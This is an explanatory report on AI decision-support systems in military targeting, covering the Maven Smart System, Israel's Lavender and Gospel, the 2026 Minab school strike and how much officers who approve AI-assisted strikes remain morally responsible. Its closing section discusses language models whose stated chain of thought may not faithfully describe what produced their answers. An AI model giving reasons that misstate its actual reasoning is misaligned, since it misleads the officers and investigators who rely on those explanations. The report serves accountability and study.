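# AI in warfare: how visible its role is, and whether officers remain morally responsible

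## What do AI systems do in a military strike, and who is supposed to answer for it?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in war mostly to handle information. Software sorts drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals, marks objects that may be worth attacking, and ranks them for people to consider. Such programs are AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and propose or rank options for a human to accept or reject. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists as examples the American Maven Smart System, the Israeli programs Gospel and Lavender, and the Ukrainian Delta, GisArta and Kropyva. *Beyond Targeting*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, argues that nearly any military decision process with large volumes of mixed data could benefit from such software. Most of the debate is still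 about targeting, because an error there can kill the wrong people and leave it unclear how much of the blame belongs to the officer who approved the strike.

### One target, from sensor to strike

The steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result form the targeting cycle, also called the kill chain. Doctrines differ between countries. The American doctrine, *Joint Publication 3-60* (US Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018), divides the cycle into six phases and allows some of the steps to run at the same time. An invented case can show how people and software divide the work. Its human roles come from the American doctrine, and the software's role comes from two later accounts: *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and *What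 Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

Suppose a commander has told her staff to cut the enemy's supply of rockets, and a warehouse on the edge of a town may hold some of them.

The first step is collection, in which intelligence staff decide where to direct drones, satellites and radio receivers, and software combines the feeds on one map. In an interview quoted by CSIS, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimated that about 97 per cent of the time used to be spent getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it.

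The next step is detection. A computer-vision model, a program trained to recognise kinds of object in images, labels several lorries outside the warehouse as rocket carriers and draws a box round each on an analyst's screen. The analyst looks at the images and confirms or rejects the label. A language model may also search weeks of earlier detections and find a pattern, such as the same lorries appearing every third night.

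To nominate the warehouse, the analyst opens an electronic target folder with intelligence on what the building does for the enemy and why hitting it would serve the commander's aim. The staff of the air or land commander then put the warehouse forward. Software can rank it against other candidates, and Blanchard and Bruun write that militaries reportedly already use AI for this. They add that a system can also flag a man as a possible target because data on his daily habits correlate with those of other suspects.

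During verification, a commander who sees a high risk that her staff have misread what a building is for, or that civilians also use it, can ask the intelligence agencies for a non-binding second opinion. In every case, a board or similar body must validate the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire). The staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Software can retrieve everything on file about an address in seconds, but it will miss anything nobody has recorded, such as a clinic that rented the upper floor last month.

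A military lawyer, called a staff judge advocate in the US, reviews the case. She asks whether the warehouse is a lawful military target and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain. She then advises the commander, who makes the decision. AI has been marketed for related work too. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot, purportedly trained on military doctrine and humanitarian law, to help choose the munition for a target.

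The collateral damage estimate forecasts harm to civilians and their property. It depends on the weapon, so staff match weapons to the target at the same stage. Software can list the aircraft and missiles within reach and compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Trained and certified staff normally make the estimate itself, though some commentators expect AI to improve it by mapping critical infrastructure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff forbid anyone to authorise a strike that may hurt civilians "solely" through a mechanistic or numeric process, or on casualty estimates alone. If the expected damage exceeds the criteria for the theatre, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

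The commander, or an officer to whom she has delegated the authority, decides whether to approve the strike. Software sends the request up the chain of command and returns the decision. A unit plans the mission, and a crew releases the weapon. Analysts then assess the damage by comparing images from before and after the strike, and software can do part of this comparison too. Their findings are used in choosing the next round of targets.

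The warehouse would be a planned target, so the staff would have time for all of this. If a loaded rocket lorry drives out of the gate, they switch to what the doctrine calls dynamic targeting, usually within the current 24 hours, and must answer the same questions in whatever time is left.

A person acts at every one of these steps, but the people at the later steps depend on the earlier ones. The commander and her lawyer both judge a folder that began with a box on a screen. Blanchard and Bruun warn that relying on AI outputs early in the cycle may make it harder to tell afterwards how a decision to use force came about.

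### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. People decide in advance and in general terms what it should attack, for example by specifying a type of target, an area and a duration, and the weapon applies these criteria to whatever it encounters. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons operate only in the part of the cycle where the attack takes place. Decision support can be used at any point, although Blanchard and Bruun think its use in setting a campaign's overall goals is still more aspiration than fact.

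An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something intervenes. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, it causes no harm until a human believes the output and acts on it. Safety measures for autonomous weapons therefore concentrate on limiting and supervising the machine, while those for decision support depend on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

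In practice, a system can shift between supporting an operator's decision and acting without one. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires without waiting for the operator. A similar shift can happen without a change of mode. Blanchard and Bruun describe a worst case in which speed and misplaced trust turn the operator into a passive approver, so that a decision-support system effectively becomes an autonomous weapon.

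For years diplomats focused mostly on autonomous weapons. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), Jimena Viveros Álvarez, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, argued that the hasty deployment of AI to help militaries select and engage targets, already under way, was more worrying. That is one reason the question of officers' responsibility arises mainly with decision support today. The other is that decision support leaves an officer to approve the strike. After a strike by an autonomous weapon, one can doubt whether anybody chose that particular target, whereas an officer clearly approved the strike on the warehouse. It is still unclear how meaningful her approval was, given what she could see, how long she had and whether she could realistically have refused.

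### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System, a software platform that grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner in the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took Google's place and is now the platform's main builder.

Maven takes in the feeds from the warehouse example: drone video, satellite and radar imagery, intercepted signals, and documents. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 separate data sources in 2024, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. Users get a shared map with labelled objects, an algorithm that proposes and ranks aircraft or other means for a given strike, and a channel for ordering the strike and watching its effects.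 Until recently, staff moved this work by hand across eight or nine systems, as Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026. Language models, added later, let analysts ask questions in ordinary English and request possible courses of action. The model used was Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over contract terms, which included a limit on use in fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. The order did not end Claude's use in Maven at once. CSIS, writing after the order, described Claude as having powered Maven's language functions up to then, and found it unclear which other company's model, if any, would join the platform.

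Maven has spread quickly. In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Defense News, 2024) described this as a step from a prototype with a limited number of operators to thousands of users at five regional and functional commands. By the time of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces were using Maven in combat. In March 2026 the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered that it become a programme of record, which gives it a stable place in the Pentagon's budget. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

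The number of people who use it is less certain. CSIS gives more than 20,000 for May 2025 and infers about 80,000 a year or so later, but the second figure relies on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. That figure would also include people who do not choose targets. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Stanley was describing uses in logistics, supply, readiness and budgeting.

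Writing about Maven often repeats the claim that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched a cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The claim comes from Emelia Probasco of CSET, whose *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) studied how the Corps developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Her team watched one exercise and interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, without attributing quotations to them. The claim is a strong one because, she says, the Iraq cell is widely considered the most efficient in American military history.

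The claim is about staffing, though. Probasco studied how the Pentagon managed to buy and build the software, and she deliberately left out details of the system because it was in operational use. She does not define the "performance" that the smaller cell matched, and she gives no error rates, figures for civilian harm or measure of how well people judged the targets they approved. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, where no civilians were at risk. She also does not say whether the 20 include the company engineers her team saw working beside the soldiers. Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the *time* needed to target accurately, but she reports a hundredfold difference in the number of people and gives no figure for time or accuracy.

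Figures on accuracy are scarce and old. A short news summary, *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, mentions tests in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts from the same Corps. The software has changed a great deal since, so those figures are a poor guide to its accuracy now, but they show why the staffing comparison cannot replace a test of accuracy. Probasco's interviewees reported that operators switched algorithms off when they noticed the accuracy falling. CSIS asserts that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but offers no measurement of either.

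### What it takes to be responsible

A person is morally responsible for an outcome if it is appropriate to praise or blame her for it. Philosophers usually set two conditions, control and knowledge. Control means that what she did made a difference and she could have done otherwise. Knowledge means that she understood what she was doing, or would have understood it if she had taken reasonable care.

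If the clinic above the warehouse appeared in no file and no reasonable check would have revealed it, the commander had control but lacked knowledge, and it is hard to blame her for the patients' deaths. If another pass by a drone would have shown people queuing at the door, and there was time for one, her ignorance is partly her own doing and excuses her much less. An analyst who knew about the clinic and reported it, but had no power to stop the strike, had knowledge without control. Both conditions come in degrees, so an officer with twenty minutes and access to the original video has more of each than one with twenty seconds and a score.

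Lawyers have reached a similar conclusion. Blanchard and Bruun report a broad view that humans must remain able to reasonably foresee and control the behaviour and effects of any weapon they use, both to meet their legal duties and to make accountability possible.

Legal liability depends on what a particular body of law forbids and what state of mind it requires, so a person can behave badly without committing a crime. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A commander may owe her superiors a full explanation of a strike for which nobody should blame her, while a careless analyst may deserve blame and never have to explain himself to anyone.

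### Three complaints and the official answer

Critics of AI in targeting make three claims, and they are easy to run together.

One argument is that AI makes the use of force less visible. Even the users of a complex model may be unable to explain its outputs, which reflect choices made at different times by many people, including designers, data suppliers and staff officers. Blanchard and Bruun say this makes it difficult to trace the grounds for a recommendation, but that the effect on accountability needs more study.

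The second claim concerns the decision itself. Critics fear that targeting by computation encourages dehumanisation, which means perceiving or treating people as less than human, for instance as scores or data points. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, argues that over-reliance on computational models may displace the qualitative judgement of context needed to weigh civilian harm lawfully, and so make that harm seem normal. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, a commentary from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), focuses instead on pace, arguing that human judgement turns into procedure when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

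Third, critics say that responsibility moves away from officers. They may mean that officers feel less responsible, that other people blame them less, or that they actually are less responsible because they no longer have enough control and knowledge. One of these can be true without the others, so an officer may feel blameless but still be to blame.

"We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in 2026, according to Lyngaas's CNN report *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. A Pentagon official told CNN that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool, and pointed to a 2023 directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kahn and colleagues, writing from outside government, similarly argue that what people describe as a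 software fault is usually human error, unless a military's own procedures direct operators to follow the machine uncritically.

The official answer matches the doctrine on who approves strikes. It is also useful because it lets every officer know beforehand that she cannot blame the software. But it assigns responsibility by rank and role, which does not give her the control and knowledge that would make blame fair. Whether officers have those depends on how the work is done in practice. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that an investigation into a mistaken strike would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including the output of any AI system behind it. To judge that, an investigator would have to know what the system showed the officer and what she could have done to check it.

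## What is known about how AI was used to pick targets in Gaza and Iran?

Whether an officer could reasonably rely on a system's output depends on the strike, and the public record of the two best-known wartime cases is incomplete. In Gaza, Israel used programs called Lavender and Gospel to propose people and buildings for attack. In Iran, a strike on the first day of the 2026 war hit a primary school in Minab, while American staff were using Maven to prepare targets. Satellite images, missile fragments and official statements document parts of both cases. But most accounts of what the software did come from anonymous officials, and the Israeli and American governments deny or decline to confirm much of what those officials say.

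### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel has acknowledged Gospel, an AI system that proposes buildings and other structures as targets. In November 2023 the Israeli military described it on its website as a tool for producing targets at a fast pace. Another system, Lavender, proposes people as targets. Almost all public information about how it worked comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers whom the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed for *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call.

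According to the officers, before the war the military bombed individuals in their homes only if they were senior commanders, whom analysts researched one at a time. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target for such bombing, whatever his rank. Analysts could not research tens of thousands of people by hand, so the military turned to Lavender, which was trained on data about known militants. Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names from its lists and judged about 90 per cent correct. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted staff when a listed man entered his family home.

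Abraham shared the accounts with the Guardian, which published the military's reply with its own report, *'The machine did it coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024). The military denied using any AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person was one. It said the program was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The table compares the officers' main claims with the military's answers.

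| Reported by unnamed officers | The Israeli military's answer |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants | The database is not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack |
| The system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases | No figure in its statement |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man | Analysts must examine each target independently |
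| Commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior operative | Forces weigh each strike individually and do not attack if the expected harm is excessive |

The military and the officers may partly be describing the same thing. A program that compares a man's records with those of known militants is cross-referencing intelligence, and if it turns the comparison into a score, it is also predicting whether he is a militant. Their accounts of the analysts' reviews could both be accurate, because the military stated what analysts must do and the officers described what happened in practice. Nobody outside the military can check, because it hasn't released the lists or any record of the reviews.

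If the 10 per cent applied to the whole list of 37,000, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Israel did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of deaths. Checking a sample of several hundred names is enough to estimate the share of errors to within a few percentage points, but not to identify which of the unchecked names are wrong. The estimate also depends on who counts as an operative. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, objected that the training data included civil defence workers. A reviewer who used the same loose definition would have counted a civil defence worker as correctly identified. If officers checked only that the target was a man, they would have missed male civilians, such as teachers, who were listed by mistake.

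### How commanders set the error rate

To turn scores into a list of targets, someone has to choose a cut-off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program scores 10,000 men, of whom 1,000 are fighters. With a cut-off of 90, it might list 500 men, 25 of them civilians (an error rate of 5 per cent). With a cut-off of 70, the same program might list 1,200 men, 360 of them civilians (30 per cent). By lowering the cut-off, the commander adds 365 fighters and 335 civilians to the list, without any change to the program or any technical mistake. This trade-off exists in any system that separates two groups imperfectly.

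One of Abraham's sources said the number of people on the list kept changing because it depended on how strictly the military defined a Hamas operative.

Kahn and colleagues also say, in a footnote, that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels human commanders accepted. They call early reports that operators would have only seconds to decide on a strike "likely incorrect". They cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin and say the controversy is beyond the scope of their paper. One footnote cannot settle how long reviews took, and they may be disputing a slightly different claim. Abraham's officers said they *spent* about 20 seconds on a name, but they could have had more time and been told that a quick look was enough.

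The New York Times later reported a similar decision about civilian deaths. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024), by Kingsley, Odenheimer and colleagues, describes an order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules of engagement had changed after that date, and maintained that its forces complied with the law. The change is better established than the figures on Lavender because the military confirms it, though not the details.

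The dispute over the 20 seconds therefore matters less than the attention it has received suggests, because under either account people above the reviewing officer had decided how much error was tolerable. If the officers' account is right, the reviews were too short to catch the errors that the cut-off let in. If Kahn and colleagues are right, officers had time to check but worked to a standard of confidence that still allowed errors through.

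### What the evidence documents at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the branch of Iran's armed forces that answers to its supreme leader. The building had once been inside the base's perimeter. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that dates the wall between them to between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post, in an analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the wall to 2015 and reports that separate entrances had been added by early 2016. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games.

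The physical evidence points to an American missile. Just Security reports that munitions experts who examined images of the fragments for NBC News and CNN found them consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, and that the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. The investigative group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door the same day. The number of missiles that hit the school is less certain. Just Security describes three impacts, Bloomberg and a UN fact-finding mission report two missiles, and the Associated Press reports only "at least one".

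President Trump said on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran" but offered no evidence, according to ProPublica. His administration has never formally accepted responsibility. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to the newsletter article *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Unnamed officials had told reporters much the same in March.

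Published death tolls range from 156 to at least 175. Minab's prosecutor gave the lowest figure, and the UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Shalev reports both counts and adds that fifteen of the children were six years old. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and early American articles reported as many as 175. The mission's count is the only one from independent investigators, and it is close to the prosecutor's. In July, the Associated Press found that there was still no final accounting of what had happened, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

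### How the school stayed on the target list

In September 2026, Bloomberg published the fullest account of the errors, based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. All were anonymous, and some were involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises their account at length. The officials described a series of failures, most of which did not require any AI, although NDTV's headline emphasises it.

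The oldest error was in the main intelligence database that American staff use for targeting, which still listed the site as an IRGC facility after the school had opened. In 2019, intelligence analysts recorded the changes to the site in a system that was not connected to the main database, so the old classification remained. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry.

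The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had also used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the other dates, because an image taken seven years before the strike would be from about 2019, when the wall was already up and a commercial satellite had photographed the football pitch. The image may have been older than the report suggests, or too coarse to show such details, or an analyst may have mistaken the school for a barracks, in which case a newer image might not have helped.

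Three sources told CNN that the military ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence before the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the sources are right, not knowing about the school is a much weaker excuse for anyone who received those warnings.

The timetable left little time to recheck targets. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time for finalising them. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average does not show how long anyone spent on a target, because many people worked in parallel and had prepared much of the list before the war. But this preparation makes the haste harder to excuse. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel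 in the Pentagon general counsel's office, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as responding to an attack with no time to plan, especially in operations launched by choice.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. At Central Command, which ran the attack, the team shrank from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. The rules did not require a review, and the officials said only that one could have reduced the risk. But a specialist's job is to ask who uses a building now, and a recent commercial photograph would have helped to answer that.

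The last failure, the officials said, was that some personnel at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. NDTV reports that it remains unclear why they expected this.

Flagging outdated intelligence is easier than flagging inconsistent intelligence. To flag an outdated entry, a program needs only the date when somebody last checked it, and it could warn the user about any entry last checked more than, say, two years ago. To flag an inconsistency, it needs both of the conflicting records. The analysts' observations from 2019 were in a system cut off from the targeting database, and there is no public account of whether that system fed Maven. If it did not, Maven could not have found the contradiction.

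Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not the company's job to answer for the data in the system or to find flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. After the strike, Palantir reportedly changed its software to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The change suggests that the company was able to build the check that personnel wrongly believed they already had, though it does not prove that the earlier version was defective.

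### Did Maven propose the school?

Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that the Minab school went into Maven with other potential targets, still under its old classification, and came out among the targets recommended for the first day, according to NDTV's summary. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the same account and adds that Bloomberg's report describes Maven as informing a human decision and does not suggest that the software ordered or carried out the attack. The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor publicly denied the officials' claim, and Palantir's published reply does not address it.

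People had classified the school as a naval building years earlier, and Maven relied on that classification. It reportedly "proposed" the site only in the sense that it put a site already in the files on the list for the opening day. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Maven misidentified the school from an image. Nobody has said publicly how it ranked the school, or whether planners would have struck the site that day without the recommendation.

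An earlier New York Times report, published in March and relayed by Futurism, described a smaller role for the software. It cited a preliminary finding that officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. This does not contradict Bloomberg, since officers could have prepared the coordinates for a target that Maven had also recommended. But the finding means that people handled the site's details shortly before the strike and could have noticed that they were old.

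The role of Claude, the language model then inside Maven, is even less clear. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that, contrary to widespread early accounts, a chatbot like Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing the target. The number of targets suggested is close to the number struck, but that does not show they were the same targets. No public source ties Claude to the school in particular.

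The evidence that Maven helped choose targets in the campaign as a whole is much stronger. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help select weapons. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express) reports that Cooper also said publicly that AI helped his staff process huge amounts of information, while humans made the final decisions about what to attack and when.

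### The case for blaming people

Within three weeks of the school strike in Iran, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed humans, not AI, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They were responding to critics who had quickly suspected the software. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, though EconoTimes notes that this was his own assessment and not a finding of the inquiry.

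In March, officials went further and told the New York Times that the strike was ultimately "human error", whatever the investigation might conclude about AI. Investigators were still examining whether AI models or data programs had caused the mistake, so the officials were stating a policy on where blame should go rather than a finding. Their statement leaves open which person made the error and whether that person could realistically have avoided it.

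Legal scholar Rebecca Crootof blames the institution rather than the individual. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares the Minab strike with two American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other hit misidentified people in 2021 and killed ten civilians. The United States called both tragic. The 2015 strike happened two years before Project Maven began, so a military can misidentify a target without the program. The comparison supports her claim that the Pentagon's own practices need fixing. Maven may still have made a difference in 2026, because a familiar kind of error can become more frequent when the same staff process many more targets.

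By late November, some of the criticism had shifted to the pace of targeting. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that former officials said the systems largely worked as programmed and the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that the military uses such systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. Feldstein thought leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. By the end of the war's first month, the number of targets struck had reached 13,000.

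"The software worked" is the least informative of these positions, because a program that correctly ranks targets from a false database works as designed and still recommends a school. Bloomberg's account supports the claim that people were at fault, but it also describes software that let them handle in minutes a list that used to take hours, and that some of them trusted to do a check it did not do. Although people chose to use it that way, their choice of software was one of the things that went wrong.

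### What the UN mission found

On 17 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts led by the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain, published a report on Iran's repression of protests and American conduct in the war. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the report is not legally binding.

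The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. It rejected the idea that a missile had gone astray or that the damage had spread from an attack on the naval base. The school was clearly identifiable as a civilian building, and the mission found no evidence of military use.

*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, says the US "intentionally targeted a school building". This is accurate about where the missiles were aimed, but readers could easily misunderstand what the Americans knew. The UN mission said the US struck "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission called this recklessness, more than mere negligence, and blamed the failure to update the intelligence and confirm that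 the building was a military objective. It did not say in that passage that anyone set out to kill schoolchildren. Whether recklessness is enough for criminal liability is a separate legal question.

The mission's account differs from Bloomberg's on one point. The mission says that the US relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and failed to verify this adequately. The officials in Bloomberg's account describe a fixed site that stayed on a list because of an old classification. Both may be true, if a tip about the commander raised the priority of a building already in the database. But the difference matters for judging Maven's role, because a tip about the commander's whereabouts that morning would be recent intelligence, and a program that flags old entries would not have flagged it.

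The mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, according to Shalev. It could establish what the building looked like from above and where the missiles landed, but it had no official American account of what was on the officers' screens. A White House spokesperson responded by denouncing the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, Gulf News reports. Neither response, as quoted, includes a different account of how the school became a target. The mission also found that a strike the same day on a sports centre in Lamerd was a war crime, and said it killed 22 civilians. Central Command denies attacking that city.

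### The Pentagon's unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon's investigation could answer most of these questions. It began in March, and investigators have interviewed service members who took part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg it had been nearly complete for several months. In mid-October, sources said Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report back until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing, and members of Congress kept asking for the report. In early December, there was still no news of its publication.

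The claim that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike comes from people describing an official inquiry, and for now nobody outside the government can check their description against its text. Several of the other failures are better supported. Anyone can buy the satellite images, and the New York Times and CNN independently reported the outdated intelligence, though they also relied on unnamed sources.

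### Comparing the two cases

Before any individual strike in Gaza, commanders reportedly widened the class of people to be bombed from senior figures to every member of Hamas's armed wing, which created the demand for tens of thousands of names. They then accepted a list they believed was about 10 per cent wrong, and decided how closely officers had to check it. If this account is right, accepting errors was close to a policy, because those who approved the list expected some names to be wrong, though they could not tell which. An officer who rejected every name he doubted would have worked more slowly than his superiors wanted.

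No report from Iran describes a tolerated error rate. The administration's demand for a huge first-day assault set the pace, and cuts to civilian-protection staff removed people who might have slowed it. The mistaken strike on the school came from an entry that nobody had corrected and that, if CNN's sources are right, officials had been warned not to trust. One known mistake among more than 1,000 strikes would be a rate below 0.1 per cent, but the real rate can't be calculated because other mistakes may have gone unreported. The school became known because more than a hundred children died in a building that anyone could find on a satellite image. Newspapers might never learn of a strike on a wrongly identified house with four people in it.

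The reviewing officers also faced different problems. According to Abraham, an officer in Gaza knew that the list contained mistakes but had little means of finding them in 20 seconds. At Minab, staff had a way to find the mistake, since a recent photograph would probably have shown the playground, but some of them seem to have believed that the software had already checked for problems.

Israel has not disclosed what score put a person on Lavender's list, how that cut-off changed during the war, or how many of those killed were listed because of where it was set. At Minab, the public does not know who approved the strike, how long that person had to decide, or whether the screen showed how old the image and the classification were. If it did, the officer approved the strike despite a warning. If it showed only an entry for an IRGC facility that looked current, much of the fault lies with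 whoever decided what the officer would see.

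## Can an officer or an investigator find out why the system recommended a target?

An officer who approves a strike and an investigator who examines it afterwards both need to know why the system recommended the target. A system is opaque when someone who needs to know how it reached a result cannot find out, whatever the cause. Inside a military, opacity has three main causes. A learned model may calculate its score in a way that nobody can follow. The data behind the score may have passed through so many systems that the user cannot see how old they are or where they came from. And the force may have kept no record of what the screen showed and what the officer did. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. Secrecy towards outsiders is a different problem, because the military has the information but withholds it.

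### A score without a rule

A programmer writing an ordinary program to spot rocket lorries might include a rule to flag any vehicle longer than ten metres with a launch rail. An investigator could read the rule and judge whether it was a good one. A computer-vision model contains no such rule. During training, a program shows it thousands of labelled pictures and, after each mistake, slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. When a new drone image arrives, the model combines the pixel values with these parameters in many rounds of arithmetic. The last round produces a score, say 0.81 for "rocket carrier".

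Engineers can print out every parameter, but there may be millions of them, and usually no single one corresponds to a launch rail. The model may have learned to react to camouflage netting, because most of the rocket carriers in its training pictures were under a net.

An investigator can test that suspicion by editing the net out of the image, running the model again and comparing the scores. If the score drops from 0.81 to 0.30, the net contributed heavily to this detection. The test doesn't show how the model will treat the next image.

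Officers can also rely on an instrument they do not understand, if it has a good test record in similar conditions. Maven's accuracy varies greatly with conditions. It fell to 30 per cent in snow during early testing, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that accuracy can drop below 30 per cent in desert terrain like that of western Iraq. An officer who knows only the average accuracy cannot tell how far to trust what the system identifies in the current conditions.

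### What a language model's stated reasons can establish

Unlike a vision model, a language model can give reasons in plain English when a user asks for them. Maven used at least one language model besides Claude. Just Security reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer swore in a June 2026 court filing that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

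Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it correctly describes what led to the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that each step make a difference to the conclusion, that the conclusion really depend on the steps, and that the text include every important cause. They also ask for sound reasoning, but less strictly, since a model can reason badly and describe its bad reasoning accurately.

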